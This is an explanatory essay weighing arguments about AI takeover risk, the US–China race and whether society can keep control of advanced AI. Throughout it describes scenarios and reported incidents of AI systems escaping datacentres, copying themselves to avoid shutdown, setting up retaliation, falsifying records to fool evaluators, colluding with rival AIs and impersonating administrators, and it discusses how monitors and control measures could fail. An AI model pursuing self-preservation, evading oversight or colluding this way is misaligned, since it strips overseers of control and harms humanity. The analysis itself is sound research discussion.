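The jump might also be less abrupt than the probe comparison implies. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* allows that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected more powerful AIs later. A failed attempt would be a warning, although it would not show how an AI that was almost sure of winning would behave. Discussing *The Problem*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the case for expecting a takeover becomes more complicated if AI takes several years to go from competing with human professionals to outclassing them. Developers could use those years to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and could use the systems they studied for alignment research.

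### MIRI's response to AI 2027

MIRI published *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response to the scenario, in April 2025. It gives one author's opinions, not those of the whole institute. It calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

Several of these concern Agent-4, which stays in its datacentre while the committee decides what to do with it. The MIRI author expects such a model to have read AI 2027 and to foresee the risk of shutdown. It would copy itself elsewhere as a precaution and set up a mechanism to retaliate if anyone switched it off. It might also campaign for legal personhood, and the author thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host it in return for its help.

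Some of this looks less far-fetched after 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents inside OpenAI began to escape in May and soon reached the internet. The MIRI author had tentatively dated escape attempts to August 2027. But these agents were trying to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, which differs considerably from Agent-4's plan to control its successor.

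The author also doubts that the politics of the slowdown ending are realistic. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would want to keep control of AI, but because they are used to managing people, they would probably ask for better oversight rather than a fundamentally different kind of mind. If one country went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both paused, some researchers would take their models to a third country and carry on, and both governments would probably cheat. The author also finds the lack of partisan conflict before the 2028 American election implausible, and expects Trump to seek a third term if AI is going well.

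The author supports keeping models' reasoning readable, but also raises a technical worry about how OpenBrain arrives at Safer-2. The worry is that selecting hard for models that seem safe can favour models that are good at seeming safe. If so, Safer-2 could have passed OpenBrain's inspection while still misaligned.

Apart from that warning, most of these objections concern people's ability to cooperate and an AI's ability to escape, so they do not show that alignment would fail however slowly developers worked. The author is hopeful about long delays, and thinks humanity will probably be safe if it reaches 2050 without handing the planet to AI or causing some other huge disaster. The author also already sees useful alignment work on existing models. MIRI says alignment work could easily take several generations of researchers.

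Kokotajlo himself told Rodriguez that the slowdown ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. He and MIRI agree that a few months would probably not be enough, but disagree about whether a decade of serious work might be.

### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea that catastrophe follows from how AI training works. The usual argument, he writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is that a model trained on a wide range of tasks learns to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with most of them, and eventually seeks it at humanity's expense.

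Amodei thinks this argument implicitly assumes that a model pursues "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and chooses its actions purely for their results. Anthropic's research has found that models are messier than this. During pre-training a model learns to imitate many human characters, or personas, and later training mostly seems to select among them. Later training can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model need not work out for itself that power would help. Amodei also distrusts predictions from first principles about how training will generalise, because in his experience neat theories about AI often turn out to be wrong.

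Amodei considers misalignment a real risk, though he does not think it is inevitable or that theoretical arguments alone make it probable. Models have already shown deception, blackmail and other behaviour their developers did not want, and some future misbehaviour could be both persistent and destructive. For example, a model might copy the rebellious AIs in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals.

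Yudkowsky argues that the number of goals a superintelligence has makes no difference, in reply to the charge that he assumes a single one. He uses examples with one goal because they are easier to explain. If a superintelligence wants a hundred things and a modest amount of resources fully satisfies ninety-nine of them, the hundredth still gives it a use for everything else within reach. The MIRI response to AI 2027 predicts that early human-level AIs will have "a messy hodgepodge of random desires", much as people do.

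This answer addresses the word "single" better than it addresses personas. If concern for people were among the ninety-nine easily satisfied wishes, a superintelligence could look after them using very few of its resources, and it might do so. Human characters usually include some concern for people. Amodei's evidence therefore matters most if it shows that models acquire that concern and keep it through further training.

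The MIRI author expects AIs to lose much of their original character as they improve themselves, because they would try to remove their own inconsistencies and build successors that pursue goals more single-mindedly. Amodei accepts part of this, since he says models become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. In AI 2027, training on such tasks also wears away the model's helpful character.

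Current models also don't show what later ones will be like if AI takes over AI research and, within a year or two, produces systems that work quite differently. Amodei's warning about neat theories weakens both MIRI's confidence that human-like motives will disappear and any confidence that they will last.

### What this means for the race

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it does not matter who wins the race. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies dismisses the hope that a responsible company or country could get there first: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." On this view, a race is still harmful because it brings the catastrophe sooner and leaves less time to agree on a halt. But ending the race would not prevent the catastrophe if a company kept building at its own pace.

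Amodei disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. The comparison holds only if nobody can see the danger coming, and Amodei disputes that.

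Amodei's follow-up essay in November argued that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His disagreement with MIRI is therefore more about whether safe development is possible than about what a company should do if it isn't.

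Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, takes a position between them. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback makes sense only if the winner has some chance of controlling what it builds.

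MIRI holds that the only adequate response is a worldwide ban, lasting at least until scientists agree that they can build a superintelligence safely. If one cautious company halts, that alone does not stop the others. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even a company that believes it has to race should be begging world leaders to end the race, given that Amodei himself has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

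People argued publicly in November 2026 about whether such a company should also quit the race. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, supports a global pause but opposes pressing safety-minded companies to stop alone. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument as being that a global pause probably will not happen, and that humanity's chances would then depend partly on having frontier companies that take alignment seriously. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, those companies have almost no chance of success, so very little would be lost if they left, and their departure might alarm others into stopping.

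Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), proposes a version that gives up less. One company would stop training more capable models and move those staff to alignment and product work. It would resume if its rivals did not pause too. Alexander's worry about losing a careful competitor would then apply only during the pause. By MIRI's reasoning, though, the pause would prevent a catastrophe only if the rivals also paused.

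## The case for staying ahead of rivals

Scott Alexander's worry about losing the careful competitors is close to the reason Anthropic gives for building frontier models. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave it to others. It calls this position "a calculated bet", in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a critical commenter on the forum Hacker News. The White House also wants to stay ahead, but its rival is China, and it sees slowing down as the danger. Both positions assume that someone else will build the most powerful systems if the careful or democratic side holds back.

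### Whether someone else would build it

Amodei defended that assumption in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges from enough data and computing power. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote. If every company in the democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to continue, because nobody could make them stop.

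He is probably right about companies, since several American developers are within months of one another. The claim about countries is weaker. Chinese developers would probably continue, but perhaps more slowly, because some of them train on the outputs of stronger American models and most are short of chips. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and roughly 10% in China. The case for racing holds only if a rival would build superintelligence about as soon as the leader would have.

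Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superintelligent AI in OpenAI's Superalignment team, expected any treaty to fail. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript with a chapter titled *The Free World Must Prevail*, which compares AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained almost nothing. If both had cut to zero, a few secret warheads would have given the side that cheated an overwhelming advantage. Aschenbrenner thought an AI treaty would resemble cutting to zero if a lead of only a few months were decisive. Each government would be tempted to run a secret project and would fear that the other already had one. Kannegieter (2024) thought the manuscript's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

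Believing in a race can also help to start one. The reply *Against Aschenbrenner* calls *Situational Awareness* "performative" because describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes that dangerous world more likely. The reply draws on Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that countries failed to remove the existential threats of the twentieth century because they treated them as threats to the nation rather than to humanity. In a recent example, Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 while also backing limits on China's access to chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

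Talk cannot be the whole cause of the race, since AI's commercial and military value would attract both countries anyway. But Amodei dismisses the belief that doom is inevitable as "self-fulfilling". The same objection applies to his claim in January that even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", and eight months later he was proposing to slow it.

### What a careful developer can do at the front

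Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company thinks competing helps its safety work. Some of the worst problems, such as a model clever enough to deceive its developers, may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers cannot study them in weaker ones. Some safety techniques work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a technique's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone needs to have one to prove it. *The Checklist*, an essay written at Anthropic, also treats access to frontier technology as necessary for much of the company's safety work.

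These are reasons for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but not necessarily to build them. Outside researchers could do some of the work if companies gave them access, as Anthropic now does with METR. But they would have much less say over how a company trains its next model.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Core views* that its research might speed up the technology it feared. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time it began releasing Claude, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company that stays behind the leaders can avoid speeding them up, but Anthropic now sells the highest-scoring public model.

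Each careful developer that enters the race also adds a competitor. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found *Core views* unpersuasive because it did not discuss Anthropic's own incentives to accelerate or its effect on other developers. History gives his criticism some support. Distrust of Google DeepMind helped motivate OpenAI's founders, and distrust of OpenAI helped motivate Anthropic's. Both groups may have acted reasonably, but together they turned one leading developer into three. Nobody can know how fast Google would have moved alone, and Meta and xAI might have joined the race anyway.

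A company at the front can also influence what its rivals do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. A company with mediocre models would probably have had less influence. Still, admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. He thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

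### A dictatorship nobody could overthrow

The main reason for fearing a Chinese victory is that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei expects AI to remove that limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and a system that read everyone's messages could list the government's opponents, including those who had never openly criticised it. Aschenbrenner adds near-perfect lie detection and a robot army that never mutinies. Every past dictatorship has been vulnerable to coups and revolts, but he thinks superintelligence could end nearly all such threats. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants societies to stay able to experiment and correct their mistakes.

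A permanent dictatorship in one country would be terrible for the people living there, but it would be an existential catastrophe, as defined here, only if it spread across the world or if a few such regimes divided the world between them. Amodei fears both outcomes. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

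Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. He puts that lead at 20 to 30 years, and the dead at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He thinks superintelligent researchers could make decades of military progress so quickly that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be just as decisive. It might even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by making it possible to find every enemy submarine. Amodei is less certain that deterrence would fail, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

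These are conjectures about weapons that nobody has built. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too, and China is strong in several of them. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

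China would face the same alignment problem as its rivals. A dictator can rule through AI only while the AI obeys him. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about alignment, a Chinese victory would end in an AI takeover rather than permanent Communist rule. The argument for winning the race is strongest if alignment is easy enough that a developer can manage it in a hurry.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between the two dangers. Suppose that at a careful pace, the risk of a misaligned AI taking over is 10%. If no takeover happens, there is a 40% chance that an authoritarian state gets ahead, and a 50% chance that such a state then makes its rule permanent worldwide. The total risk is 10% + (90% × 40% × 50%), or 28%. Now suppose racing raises the risk of a takeover to 25% but cuts the chance of an authoritarian lead to 10%. The total becomes 25% + (75% × 10% × 50%), or about 29%.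 In this example, racing makes permanent dictatorship much less likely but does not lower the overall risk. Other numbers could favour either side, and adding the risks together treats dictatorship and extinction as equally bad, which many people would dispute.

The calculation also leaves out the risk of tyranny by the winning side. Amodei lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might seize power with AI, but he lists democratic governments next and also includes AI companies. He wants democracies to rule out mass surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens, and thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. President Trump, by contrast, wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*.

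### Spending the lead

Proponents of leading carefully want to slow down at times on the way to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner would give up part of the American lead at the most dangerous moments, perhaps by pausing for six months or by moving a large share of computing power to alignment research. If China kept its pace, a six-month pause would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months, but it would leave a country that started two months ahead four months behind. Amodei makes the same argument for denying chips to China, which would give the democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully, while common laws restrained the race between their own companies.

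The American lead in computing power looks large enough to allow a lot of safety work. If the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, it could in principle devote half to alignment and still have more than three times China's total for everything else. But that computing power belongs to competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers, and none of them can rely on the others to devote the same share to alignment.

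Aschenbrenner would also use the lead to bargain. Once America was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. His precedent is the agreement that gave countries help with civilian nuclear power if they did not build weapons. The offer might leave the Communist Party in power in China indefinitely, but would prevent the Party from ruling anyone else. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the period before the deal would be dangerous, because the losing side would have a strong incentive to attack the leader's datacentres while it still could.

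A lead is useful only if its holder recognises when to use it, which would be difficult in the worst case Anthropic describes. *Core views* says that controlling a system more intelligent than people may be essentially impossible, and that such a world might look like a safe one until very powerful AI exists. The signs "may be sudden and hard to spot". Anthropic promised to sound the alarm if it found them, but a developer with a two-year lead might see no reason to use it until it was too late. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes the problem worse by hiding the evidence.

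Whoever holds the lead must also be willing to use it to slow down. Some people at the leading companies already think the danger is serious. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, estimated in September 2026 that there was more than a one in ten chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). That seems to be a reason to start slowing down now. Amodei has called for a slowdown, although he thinks the size of the American lead over China limits how much the democracies can slow down, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

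A larger lead leaves more room for caution, but it also makes winning look closer. Trump said the United States was leading "by a lot" and gave this as a reason to avoid disrupting the industry: "Don't kill the Golden Goose." In the race ending of the scenario AI 2027, the leaders of the fictional company OpenBrain reason much the same way, turning down China's offer of a pause because they are ahead.

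The US government has not consistently protected the lead either. Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten security as the stakes became clear. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that his forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than his political ones, and that export controls have loosened. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, case by case. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, or about a third of the country's AI computing power.

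### Speed as a form of safety

Other opponents of a slowdown see little need to give up any of the lead over rivals. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told CBS News in September, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* adds that he ruled out shipping unsafe products. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, weeks after saying that developers should pace themselves if they felt things were out of control.

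Huang's September argument would apply even without a Chinese rival, because someone who sees no danger has no reason to go slowly. But he has appealed to the rivalry at other times. TRT World's *Nvidia CEO says China will 'win the AI race'* quotes him urging America to win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". He wanted looser limits on chip sales to China because he thought the limits would push China to develop its own technology. Amodei wants tighter limits because he considers chips the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. Both have a commercial interest in the policy they support, as Nvidia would gain customers and Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors.

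Trump sees losing the race as the danger. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, adding that Washington already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Vice President JD Vance said he wanted to regulate smartly, but that companies begging for regulation seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". Suspicion of their motives is reasonable, since established companies can often bear the cost of new rules more easily than newcomers can, but it is not evidence about whether the winner could control a superintelligence.

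Croucher makes a fuller case for speed. He argues that computing power becomes more valuable as AI does more AI research, because a country with more of it can run more automated researchers and pull further ahead. He wants America to build faster, guard its chips and use its larger lead to allow more time for safety. That would mean using up the lead, and somebody would have to decide when to stop racing.

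### Telling the two positions apart

People who want to lead carefully are predicting that a developer with a comfortable lead will accept real losses when its models behave dangerously, by delaying a release, stopping a training run or moving computing power from capabilities to alignment. They are also predicting that it will do more of this when its lead is longer. If developers instead use every extra month to go faster, leading carefully will be hard to distinguish from racing.

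If faster development itself makes AI safer, dangerous behaviour should become rarer or easier to control as models improve, even if nobody slows down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, which is evidence against this. One incident does not establish a trend, so the rate and severity of such incidents across several generations of models would be better evidence.

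Both positions also assume that rivals will advance at about the same speed whatever the leader does. Researchers can test this assumption because American companies sometimes keep their best models private. If Chinese progress slows at those times, part of the competition American companies face comes from copies of their own work.

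## The case that society would keep control of advanced AI

AI 2027, MIRI and many supporters of an American lead expect the most capable AI to gain decisive power or give it to its owner. Other critics think AI could keep improving for decades without any system becoming able to take control from people, because people decide what AI is allowed to do and can use it to defend themselves.

### Capability and power

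Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over several decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they dispute that it must therefore become more powerful. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. For humanity to lose control, a capable AI would first have to gain great power and then use it against people. While alignment researchers mostly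 try to make a powerful AI safe, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from becoming powerful by limiting what it can access.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, because it compares AI with people working alone, when AI would actually compete with people who also use it. Chess programs beat everyone because chess rewards fast calculation, and few real tasks reward it as much. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount some experiments that seem to show dangerous persuasion. In one set, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, or to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

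The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind AI 2027, asks why the limit of forecasting should lie at the present human level. In 1980 a sceptic might have set the limit at the level of professional pundits, and in 2010 at that of the best individual forecasters, whom teams have since outperformed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that this history supports their view, because people improved by using better tools and will improve again by using AI. A later critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that events have already disproved both predictions or soon will.

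Even if the prediction about persuasion holds, the story's race ending could still happen. According to the story, an AI as persuasive as a skilled lobbyist would be enough, since people only have to hand over power for reasons that seem good at the time.

### Control without solving alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think an organisation can control an AI without first proving that the AI has the right goals. It can give the system only the files and tools its task requires, a rule called least privilege. It can also make the system's actions reversible, add circuit breakers that stop it when a reading crosses a safety threshold, and use simpler, more reliable AI models to monitor it. People would stay out of most individual decisions, because if they had to approve every action, they would stop paying attention or their company would lose business to a less careful rival. A growing share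 of human work would be supervising AI, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to weed out dangerous systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws and steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off, and nobody would trust that design with anything important. This protects people from an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but not from one that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can catch it by looking inside a model and by using other AIs. They may be right, but interpretability is not yet reliable enough for this.

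The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. It doubts that control would hold against a much more capable opponent. Good passwords and spam filters stop most criminals but would not stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A spy agency therefore secures its computers but also tries to make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy, which is its version of alignment.

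Competition can sometimes reward safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after deploying its cars more aggressively, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But in many older industries, such as mining and steamboats, companies neglected safety to compete until regulators made them bear the cost of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out worse, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

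They also see little reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them. There was a race to build nuclear weapons but no comparable race to build nuclear power stations. But they leave out military AI, which is a large omission because the armed forces are one of the main places where Agent-5 gains power in the race ending. The AI Futures Project also objects that the American military depends on civilian developers. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which gives the government a military reason not to restrain them.

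### Who has to adopt AI

Slow adoption would give people time to notice mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individual behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because a complicated model can fail in ways nobody foresaw. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of real cases.

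The AI Futures Project thinks people who make this case were looking at the most cautious users. While hospitals deliberated over official tools, doctors began consulting ChatGPT on their own, and 76% of the doctors in one study used it for clinical decisions. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X briefly took it down, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it was restored.

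Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. In an American Medical Association survey, many doctors used AI to transcribe notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. These numbers predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are more useful for showing how to measure adoption than for estimating its current speed.

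Average adoption may not be the right measure, because the scenario in AI 2027 depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use a new model in its own research, and its staff already know how to use it. Hospitals could take 20 years to trust AI with diagnoses, while an AI company could hand most of its research over to AI in one year.

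### What the critics now concede

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations can change. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They argue that institutions need reform and that society needs more resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and alignment only one defence among several.

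Their position on AI's role in AI research has moved further. The 2025 essay discussed this role briefly and predicted that it would grow gradually. Five months later, they conceded in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, or repeatedly improving itself. Measuring progress towards that is now the first item on their research agenda.

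Kapoor and colleagues still doubt that it is close. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials, leading AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Such results can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the trials with newer models.

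Commenting on a chart of automation that Anthropic published in September 2026, Narayanan wrote that he expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify. People would be left with the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. Relying on people for this work slows research down, which he welcomes because it gives them regular chances to see what is happening and intervene. He wrote that the balance between human and AI control could break if AI research ran as a closed loop without people.

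AI 2027 is largely a story about such a loop. If Narayanan is right about where the danger lies, he disagrees with AI 2027 mainly about whether a company will remove people from the process. Competition gives a company a reason to remove them as soon as they become the slowest part.

### Whether defences could keep up

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes a later step in AI 2027's argument. He published his response in July 2025, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* to add comments. Buterin accepts for the sake of argument that AI becomes enormously capable, but he objects that only the attacker seems to benefit in the race ending. In that ending, AI has made most diseases curable by 2029, yet a year later humanity has almost no protection against a new one.

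The plague works only if pathogens that cause no symptoms reach nearly everyone before Consensus-1 triggers them. Buterin focuses on this spread. He suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and drugs that strengthen the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission would fall by a factor of 18.

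A standard model of epidemics gives an idea of how much Buterin's defences would help. Let R be the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and z the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. If people mix evenly, z = 1 − e^(−Rz). To infect 99% of people, a virus needs an R of about 4.7. To reach that level with the defences in place, it would have to be contagious enough to have an R of about 84 without them. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R commonly estimated at 12 to 18.

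Part of that protection may not work against this weapon, because people infected with a symptomless virus would learn of it only if a test could detect a virus nobody had seen before. Without the factor of three, the required R falls to about 28. That is still higher than the R of measles, but a superintelligent designer might achieve it. The designer could also release the virus repeatedly in many places, so that the attack depended less on people infecting one another.

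Another problem is that fitting most of the world's buildings with good filters would normally take many years. Buterin answers that an economy able to cover the land with robot factories by 2030 could also install sensors and filters. That seems fair, provided somebody decides to do it early enough.

A more serious difficulty is that Consensus-1 already runs much of the world by the time it releases the plague. It would probably have designed the sensors, and other systems under its control might analyse the samples. The AI Futures Project argues more generally that there is no defence if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned. Humans in the race ending have probably lost control more than two years before anyone falls ill, and better filters would not restore it.

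Buterin's argument works much better against an AI that has not yet gained such a position. An escaped system that tried to seize power by starting a pandemic would face defences run by people and other AIs, and might fail. He extends the same reasoning to computer security, where defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, and to persuasion, where people could use their own AI to check what they read. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case, noting that Google has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. They warn that if developers stop their models from finding flaws, determined attackers will train their own.

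Whether AI favours attack or defence may differ by field. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, but vaccinating a city takes longer. An attacker needs only one field in which attack is much easier than defence. Someone must also build these defences before the emergency and keep them independent of the AI they might have to stop. Buterin therefore wants defensive technology to spread widely, instead of relying on a single well-meaning power to stay ahead.

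### Whether rival AIs would check one another

If several companies and countries have AIs of similar strength, one that tried to seize power would meet resistance from the rest. A close race, though dangerous, would then also offer some protection. Whether it does depends partly on how AI improves, as Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and a sudden breakthrough could put whoever made it far ahead before others caught up.

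If a follower is three months behind the leader on the same path, and capability on some scale doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. The ratio changes over time if capability is instead inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. When the leader has twelve months left, the follower has fifteen, so the leader is 1.25 times as capable. When the leader has one month left, it is 4 times as capable. No real system could follow such a curve all the way, but rivals that looked well matched could cease to be so within a year.

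AIs of similar strength also do not necessarily oppose each other. In a January 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, Agent-4, a misaligned AI built by the American company OpenBrain, fears that the company will shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. China's leading model, Deep-1, is also misaligned and chooses to work with Agent-4. Each would prefer to betray the other once it could win alone, but neither can, so they stay partners.

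The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, the model from Elaris, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, which leaves human experts unsure. The President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway, but it has already escaped. It offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen begin using it.

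By December 2027, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner control a large arsenal but put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they settle for a bargain with Elara-3 and the United States, enforced by a new AI. Humanity keeps Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the misaligned AIs divide the other three-quarters. In this scenario, an aligned rival saves humanity from extinction, but people still lose most of their possible future.

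An aligned AI has advantages in the scenario because it can consistently tell the truth and people who recognise it as aligned can give it far more computing power. A misaligned AI can break laws and cause harm without asking permission, which helps it most where attack is easier than defence. The scenario's author expects alignment to be easier than the rest of the AI Futures Project does, which is partly why the scenario includes an aligned AI that can bargain. Kokotajlo admitted in his comments that Agent-4 accepts its shutdown too easily in AI 2027's slowdown ending and would probably have resisted.

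Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, and also that at least one fails. If three companies each have a 50% chance of building a misaligned model and their results are independent, the chance that all three models are misaligned is 12.5%. If they share a method and its flaws, so that all succeed or fail together, the chance is 50%. Real companies lie somewhere between these cases. They use broadly similar training methods, and some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, so having several developers probably helps less than it would if their results were independent.

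In 2026, AI agents were found cooperating outside the channels their developers intended. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. Some posed as one of the wiki's administrators by copying the username with a Cyrillic letter in place of the identical-looking Latin one. These agents came from the same company and were seeking help with their work, so the incident is weak evidence that rival companies' AIs would conspire. It is a stronger reason not to assume that an AI will report another's misconduct unless its developer has tested this.

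### The charge that AI 2027 is fiction

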